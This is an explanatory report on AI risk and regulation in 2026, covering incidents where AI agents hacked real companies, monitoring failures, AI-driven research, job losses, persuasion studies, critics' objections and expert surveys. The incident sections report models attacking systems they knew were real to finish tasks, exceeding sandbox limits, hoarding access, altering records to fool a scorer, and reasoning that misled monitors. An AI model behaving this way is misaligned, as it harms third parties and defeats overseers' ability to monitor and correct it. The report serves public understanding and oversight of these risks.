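In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The model need not have intended to hide anything, since the training favoured reasoning that left shortcuts out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

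Reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such a penalty. When Anthropic ran newer monitors on the records of its incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims about a simulation misled the monitor too. Another type, which blocks harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not been running monitors on those tests. Better monitoring would have helped a great deal in July, though it would not have caught everything.

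### AI that does AI research

Correcting a dangerous model takes time, because researchers have to notice the problem, find its cause, change the training and test the result. If that takes six months and a much more capable model arrives every year, developers can fix each problem before the next model appears. But if AI speeds up development so that a new model arrives every two months, three more will have appeared by the time the first fix is ready, and each could have the same fault and greater abilities.

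It is uncertain how much AI already speeds up AI research. Google found in its October report that AI was automating some components of the research, with humans still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the whole process.

Both findings can be true, because speeding up one part of a project doesn't speed up the rest. If choosing which experiments to run takes two months of a ten-month project, making that choice instantly would save only two months.

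METR, an outside reviewer, was somewhat more worried than Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the "High" tier for AI self-improvement.

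AI could also speed up safety research, including the search for dangerous behaviour. METR and Redwood's investigators relied on AI agents to read the records of the July attack, and could not have covered so much material in six days without them. But the agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. If AI improves capabilities faster than it improves people's ability to check them, people will have less time to correct problems.

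### Engineering failure or early misalignment?

Ordinary engineering failures explain a lot of what happened in these incidents. Testers asked the models to hack, switched off safeguards, set some unsolvable tasks and left routes to the internet open. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the OpenAI breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* stresses that the hacks would not have happened without prompting. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its incidents. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold.

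An open connection explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why the model attacked after seeing signs that the company was real. Anthropic investigated this by restarting the models partway through the original incidents and changing the evidence they saw.

Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a mistaken assumption explains much of its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 behaved about the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model stopped by itself in the original incident but kept attacking in most of the reruns.

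To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a model that has an open route to the target and clear evidence that the target is real and that nobody has authorised an attack. If the model reliably stops, the incidents were mainly mistakes about the situation, and better isolation and clearer instructions should prevent most of them. If it continues, training has produced a model that will do harm to finish a task, and the behaviour could reappear wherever a barrier fails.

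OpenAI's July incident provides some evidence of the second kind, because agents joined the attack after recognising that it was out of bounds. They also regained internet access almost as soon as OpenAI rebuilt the system they had been exploiting. A single misconfiguration could be bad luck, but if agents look for another gap after each repair, repairs alone will not remove that tendency.

It is hard to test whether a model would cause real harm, because a safe test has to be a simulation and models may recognise it as one. In Anthropic's recreation of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were correct, so it is unclear whether they would do the same to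 a real company.

The evidence is strong enough to reject a purely engineering explanation. Faulty barriers gave these models the chance to break limits, but at least some did so knowingly to finish a task. The evidence is much weaker on whether models would resist correction, the step the argument depends on most. A model that acted to prevent its own retraining, or gathered access it did not need for any task, would be better evidence. Anthropic found nothing like this. Some OpenAI agents came closer. They put aside their own tasks to collect access that might be useful to the group, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents' stated aim in altering records was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

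One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, still called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

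## Harms to jobs, public opinion and the balance of power that build up gradually

Many people worry more about gradual harms that, unlike a cyberattack, have no specific date, victim or model for investigators to examine. Companies might hire fewer office workers, chatbots might shift people's opinions, and a few executives or officials might need less cooperation from everyone else.

Gradual harms have no clear start date, and the people affected often can't tell that they have been harmed. A graduate whose job application gets no reply doesn't know whether the reason was AI, interest rates or a stronger candidate. Researchers can detect the harm only by estimating what would have happened without AI, and they disagree about that. Gradual harms do leave time to respond, if people recognise them early enough.

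The frontier safety laws do not cover these harms because they count only casualties and property damage from a single incident. If AI eliminated 100,000 jobs that each paid $60,000 a year, the lost pay would be $6 billion a year, six times the laws' damage threshold. That loss would not count, because lost pay is not property damage and no single incident would have caused it.

### Fewer white-collar jobs

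The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. This estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. Continued growth would have brought the total to about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*.

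White-collar employment is about 1.5 million jobs below its earlier trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that employers would have added had the trend continued.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of trend. White-collar sectors added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), which used a slightly broader definition. If that pace had continued for another three and a half years, the gap would now be about 2.8 million jobs. Neither trend measures how many office workers employers would want today without AI.

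The report's researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Many companies hired too many people during the pandemic and later cut back, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. The timing supports these explanations, since white-collar employment started falling only five months after ChatGPT's launch. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) noted that the decline began long before AI threatened widespread job losses. But in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while across the whole economy that share hardly changed.

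A better test compares workers who face the same economic conditions but differ in how much of their work AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) did this using records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. After the researchers accounted for shocks that hit a whole firm, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. Employment among experienced workers held steady. The losses came mainly in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them, and the result held when the researchers excluded technology firms.

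High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, but a cutback mainly among junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI could look much the same.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no such effect in government survey data. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or other groups of workers. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed made no significant difference. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed.

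Studies of the whole workforce have found little change. Yale's Budget Lab found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed "remarkably steady" over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

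Layoffs have stayed low too. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that layoffs were 1% of payrolls in September 2026 and that by early November the four-week average of new unemployment claims was the lowest on record. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect layoffs to stay low for about another year. They estimate that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers and think most of the losses will come in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. If AI follows the same pattern, low layoffs in a growing economy are only weak evidence that AI won't displace many workers later.

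Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs vary widely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The rate was 4% in November 2026. However, PBS News' *Economy 'closer to 1920s' than we should be comfortable with, economist warns* (2026) reported that it had dipped partly because people left the labour force, and that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month. The labour economist Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, but in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, he expects years or decades of disruption that will often be "very unpleasant" for the workers involved.

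There is fairly good evidence that AI has made it harder for young people to start some office careers, but not yet good evidence that it has reduced employment overall.

### Persuasion, open and covert

AI can now beat expert humans at changing people's minds in a text conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI model, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

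In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

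These participants had agreed to hear an argument, but a common fear is that a company could influence its users without their agreement by changing a chatbot's instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, but users might not notice a subtler change.

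Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested that possibility in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

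The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, did detect a covert effect about a tenth the size of the open one.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention. Passing remarks were also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Even among people who did see the chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

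The two studies are compatible, because AI is very persuasive once someone agrees to argue with it, but people rarely agree to. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, about 3 points would remain. That could still decide a close election, but only if a large share of voters had taken part in such a conversation.

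A determined company might persuade people more effectively than Velez and colleagues did. They deliberately restrained their chatbot and changed only its instructions, not its training. Their study lasted only eight weeks, and people may use the same assistant for years. However, they also made persuasion easier by choosing a topic on which few Americans have firm views and by paying people to keep using the chatbot.

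### Power that depends on fewer people

Leaders need other people to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested.

Officials can check a government's power by refusing to carry out its orders, and AI could weaken this check by doing their work. If a government agency needs 1,000 analysts to monitor its critics, a hundred who object can slow the work down or tell a journalist. If AI lets the agency do the same work with ten, its director can choose ten who are loyal. Each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money, so there might be no obvious moment to object. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose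 Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2025 that a small group could eventually use AI to seize power, especially if the systems obeyed only that group.

Companies that build AI could gain a different kind of power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in an election can use the same model, its developer can decide which positions it will generate arguments for.

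The main objection is that nobody has a monopoly on AI. Several companies sell similar models, comparable models that can be downloaded follow within months, and opponents of the powerful can use them too. A small charity that can't afford professional canvassers might be able to afford an AI model that outperforms them.

This is a good answer about persuasion, because both sides can use the same tool. It is less convincing about governments, because an opposition party with access to a chatbot still doesn't have an army or the tax records.

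The argument about power also assumes two things that the evidence does not yet support. The first is that AI can replace most of the people leaders rely on, but judging by the employment figures, employers still need nearly all of their staff. The second is that AI systems will reliably do what leaders want, but in the incidents of 2026, agents broke limits that their own developers had set. The danger is plausible but mostly theoretical for now, and it would grow if AI became both more capable and more obedient.

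### Why gradual harms matter to the politics

People who find human extinction far-fetched can still fear losing their jobs to AI. In 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Later that year Senators Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that companies report layoffs caused by AI. Parents have campaigned for rules on chatbots that they say encouraged their children to kill themselves. Because these deaths are separate incidents, each falls far below the frontier laws' threshold of 50 casualties.

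Job fears have also added to a local backlash against AI's data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water. Voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures involving data centres, according to J.P. Morgan figures in Cameron (2026), *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

Concern about jobs crosses party lines. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican and former governor of Indiana, founded RAISE US together. It started with more than $500 million and chose to work with states and large employers instead of the federal government (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its first four states were Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Raimondo has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with the problem (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says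 Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*). Supporters of the frontier laws give a similar reason for turning to the states, although RAISE US offers training and incentives, not safety rules. The group is not a movement against the industry, since its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

These groups all have reason to oppose broad preemption, which could override state laws on workers and children as well as catastrophic risk. They have less reason to care about the frontier AI laws, because a developer could comply with SB 53 and still sell software that replaces every junior employee at a bank.

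Deleting the words "single incident" would not fix this, because the laws require each developer to assess what its own models might contribute to a harm, and no developer could work out its share of 1.5 million missing jobs. Support for workers would suit that problem better. For covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits of chatbots' answers, since any attempt to persuade users has to appear in the text.

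Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) worked with California's Employment Development Department to build the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, which uses unemployment insurance claims to measure job losses. But people generally need a recent job to claim, so the tracker could miss graduates who never found a job.

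## Why critics think the danger is overstated or the rules premature

Critics object to the case for regulation on different grounds. Some think AI will spread too slowly to cause a sudden disaster. Others accept that AI could do harm but say that existing tools can already do harm, that slowing AI down would cause more deaths than it prevented, or that courts can already deal with whoever is responsible.

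### AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, a "normal" technology that transformed the economy but took decades to do it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little effect on productivity figures. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

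Researchers can invent a better AI method quickly, but companies still have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor think each of these stages limits how fast AI can spread. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. The need to check that tools are safe slows adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

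They make the same argument about loss of control. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

People who expect faster change reply that advanced AI could remove the barriers itself by learning on the job and adapting to each workplace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that current data support both views. By 2025, 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, double the share in 2023, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). But people can have access to AI, or use it occasionally, without depending on it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer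 than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The employment figures for late 2026 still fit their forecast about jobs fairly well.

The argument is much weaker for misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted it for the economy but not for the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their answer to misuse is resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage from any attack, such as better-protected hospitals and power grids.

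The incidents of 2026 weakened another part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The paperclip story also came partly true. OpenAI redesigned its controls after the attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but the September breach showed that such corrections are less dependable than they had assumed.

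They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and that now looks doubtful too. AI beat professional canvassers in the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is a mild test.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk, Narayanan said this view holds unless there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, he and Kapoor expect limits outside the laboratory to slow the effects.

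### Only the harm that AI adds should count

Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because terrorists could look up pathogens before chatbots existed. Defences that keep materials from attackers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work whether or not the attacker used AI.

Critics make a similar point about hacking. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone can download these tools, they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

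The principle is sound, and the state laws already apply it through their exclusion for public information. But how much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. If each new model makes an attacker 20% more effective than the last one did, every release looks harmless, yet after ten releases the attacker is about six times as effective. The laws avoid this problem by not counting other AI models as public sources.

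The objection is strongest for hands-on biology, where the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. It has weakened most for hacking, because GPT-6.2 Astra carried out whole break-ins on a test network, whereas a fuzzer finds a flaw and leaves a person to do the rest. Defenders can use the same model, but Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and small government agencies at real risk.

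### Delay costs lives and income

Critics object that slowing AI could cause deaths by delaying new treatments. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, "a form of murder". The more someone expects from AI, the stronger the objection becomes. Many AI executives expect a century's progress within a few years, according to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). If a century's progress took ten years, a month's delay would put off ten months' worth of ordinary progress.

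The best reply comes from RAND (2026), a policy research organisation, which argues that the benefit should be judged by how much of it remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. Accidents also cause delay, as with OpenAI's September pause, which no regulator ordered. Rules can even speed up adoption. Registrations of small drones rose rapidly after federal regulators set clear requirements in 2016.

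The burden also depends on the rule. A ban on training new models could delay much useful research. Requiring developers to publish a safety framework takes staff time but need not delay a release, and none of the three state laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

This objection is in some tension with the argument about slow adoption. If hospitals will take ten years to make good use of a model, releasing it a month later does patients little harm. A critic can hold both views by arguing that regulation also slows adoption, but the frontier laws apply to developers, not hospitals.

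Nothing that happened in 2026 refutes the objection. It remains a serious argument against long pauses and a weak one against disclosure.

### Existing law already applies

Fraud and hacking are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and people can sue a company whose carelessness or defective product injures them. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Critics add that liability for actual harm spares legislators from predicting which harms will occur.

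This answer works well for an ordinary fraud or a single injury but poorly for a catastrophe, partly because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $20 million. The threat of lawsuits gives it a financial reason to spend up to $20 million on prevention, although society would benefit if it spent far more.

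Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. That could be hard after a break-in like those Anthropic found in its own records, because a victim can't sue a developer without knowing that its model was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that causation is hard to prove in liability cases and that liability could discourage useful development. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that their wider argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

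### How far experts agree

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the fear was not confined to outsiders. The statement gave no probability, date or policy, so people with very different views could sign it.

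Surveys show how much those views differ. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked about half of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The gap indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

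A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked about smaller disasters and a shorter period. It surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

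| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median about 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median about 0.4% |
| Specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | By 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
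| The same specialists, assuming practical precautions | The same | By 2030 | Mean 12% |

The 21.5% is less alarming than it looks beside the other figures, because a $100 billion loss is a much lower threshold than extinction. Participants gave 18 of the study's 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Adding those chances together would be a mistake, because the categories overlap and one disaster could make another more likely. These specialists disagreed most about the worst outcomes.

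Self-selection probably raised the estimates as well. Some of the specialists had nominated themselves, and each rated only risks in their own field. In a more extreme example, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of around 50% on a question close to Grace's before the event began. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, give much lower estimates, though no one has a record of predicting extinctions.

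Kauk asked 241 language models Grace's question, and the median answer was 10%, with most answers close together. Their agreement adds little evidence, because the models were trained on much the same human writing.

Advocates sometimes claim more agreement than exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It cites the 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, but this means most respondents put the chance below 10%. The surveys do support the weaker claim that many specialists consider the risk too large to ignore.

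The fullest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report considers it established that criminals use AI for scams and fake intimate images, that hackers use it in real attacks, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. According to the report, it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI and how many jobs will disappear. The sharpest dispute is over whether people could lose control of AI, which some experts consider implausible and others think could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues trace that dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and what access people will give it.

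Their evidence stopped in December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. They wrote that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks and could not yet work alone for long periods. Within a year, GPT-6.2 Astra was working alone for many hours to break into a test network. Their judgement that existing systems could not cause a lasting loss of control has held up so far.

Some critics think the language of the debate is itself harmful. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha complains that safety fears have taken over public discussion about once a year since 2023, and argues that talk of rogue superintelligent minds misdirects public concern. The warning about vocabulary is fair, but the attack on Hugging Face is just as worrying when described as software breaking into a company to cheat on a test.

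### The argument from precaution

Advocates don't need to show that a catastrophe is likely. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. By the same reasoning, a rule is worth having if

(reduction in the chance of disaster) × (size of the loss) > (cost of the rule).

Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and might help prevent a $100 billion disaster. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points a year, or 0.5 points over five years. The specialists in the Delphi study thought that practical precautions would cut the five-year chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 9.5 points. If they were right, a rule that achieved a twentieth of that reduction would roughly break even.

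They were not assessing any particular law, however, and may have been far too pessimistic. If the true five-year chance were 0.3%, even a rule that eliminated the danger would not be worth $500 million. Even if the risk is large, a rule's value depends on how much it reduces that risk.

The same arithmetic can justify almost anything once the loss is big enough. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a rule that lowered the chance of it by one in a billion would be worth $80 million. But nobody can tell a reduction that small from no reduction, or from a slight increase. An opponent of the rule could claim just as confidently that it had a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying the AI model that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger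 gets money from someone by promising an absurdly large reward.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject these calculations for AI altogether. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from records of millions of them, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. There is no such record or precise model for an AI catastrophe, so the probabilities are personal judgements. They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

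Precaution can also escalate. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes to restrict AI models to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

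A precautionary rule is easier to defend when there is evidence for each step from the technology to the harm, when the burden it imposes is limited, and when legislators can repeal it. It should also do some good even if the fear proves wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor use much the same test, and so support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all central parts of California's SB 53. They mainly object to licences for AI developers and bans on downloadable models, which they think would concentrate power and leave society less prepared when the restrictions failed.

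### Beliefs about probability, speed and reversibility

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true chance may be zero and research could show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements soon ruled out an impact. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project objects to setting aside a whole category of risk in this way. The asteroid also differs from AI because astronomers had seven years to take more measurements, and measuring an asteroid is harmless. If the clearest evidence that a model is dangerous comes from an attack it carries out, waiting for that evidence means letting the attack happen.

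How much time people will have to respond depends on whether AI starts to speed up its own development. Someone who expects decades of gradual change can reasonably wait for better evidence, while someone who thinks AI systems may soon build much better ones will want rules before the evidence is complete. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma."

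The two sides also disagree about which mistakes people can undo. A legislature can repeal a bad reporting rule in a year or two, although critics doubt that governments readily give up powers. A company can patch its software after a break-in, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. So far, people have stopped every AI system that escaped its limits. Critics take this as a sign that ordinary correction works, while advocates point out that nobody has yet tried it on a system capable of resisting.

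## Why advocates want binding rules and start with the states

AI companies already publish safety policies and test their models for dangerous abilities. They sometimes stop work when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Advocates of regulation still want binding rules because they think companies have weak reasons to keep their safety promises once doing so becomes expensive. Many advocates would prefer Congress to write the rules, but it hasn't, so they have gone to the states.

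### Why a company may do too little

A company bears only part of the harm its product causes. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, its developer might lose customers and face lawsuits, but most of the harm would fall on people who had never used the model.

The limit on what a developer can pay in damages matters less for the largest developers, which are now very rich. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. It could pay for the damage from a cyberattack on the scale of NotPetya several times over, but not for a pandemic as costly as COVID-19. Its share price would probably collapse after a disaster it had caused, wiping out much of its value before any victim won in court.

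Competition adds a separate problem. Suppose two AI companies are considering a safety measure that costs $1 billion. Each company that adopts it lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 2 percentage points, an expected saving of $2 billion. But the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, so its share of the saving is $200 million. If only one company adopts the measure, the resulting delay also costs it $4 billion in sales, which go to its rival.

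| Who adopts the measure | Cost to each adopter | Each adopter's own expected saving | Expected saving for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $5 billion | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Both companies | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $4 billion |

A company that acted alone would spend $5 billion to save itself $200 million. If both acted, neither would lose sales, and $2 billion of spending would save $4 billion. But each company would still pay far more than it saved, so even an agreement between them would be fragile, whereas a law could hold both to the measure.

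These numbers are invented, and a legislature wouldn't know the real ones. If the measure lowered the chance of disaster by only half a percentage point per company, the law would make companies spend $2 billion to save $1 billion. The example also assumes that the law reaches every serious competitor. A state can much more easily fine a company that does business there than punish a foreign developer whose model people download.

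Companies have other reasons to be careful. Customers don't want software that attacks other people, and many AI researchers would rather not work for a reckless employer. Anthropic hoped these pressures would lead companies to compete on safety, which it called a "race to the top".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's record is a useful test of voluntary promises because the company made an unusually strong one. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of AI ability to the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

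On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy and dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post that day.

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either.
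- Governments had been slow to act, and Washington had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later levels would need. RAND had concluded, for example, that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

All three stemmed from what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

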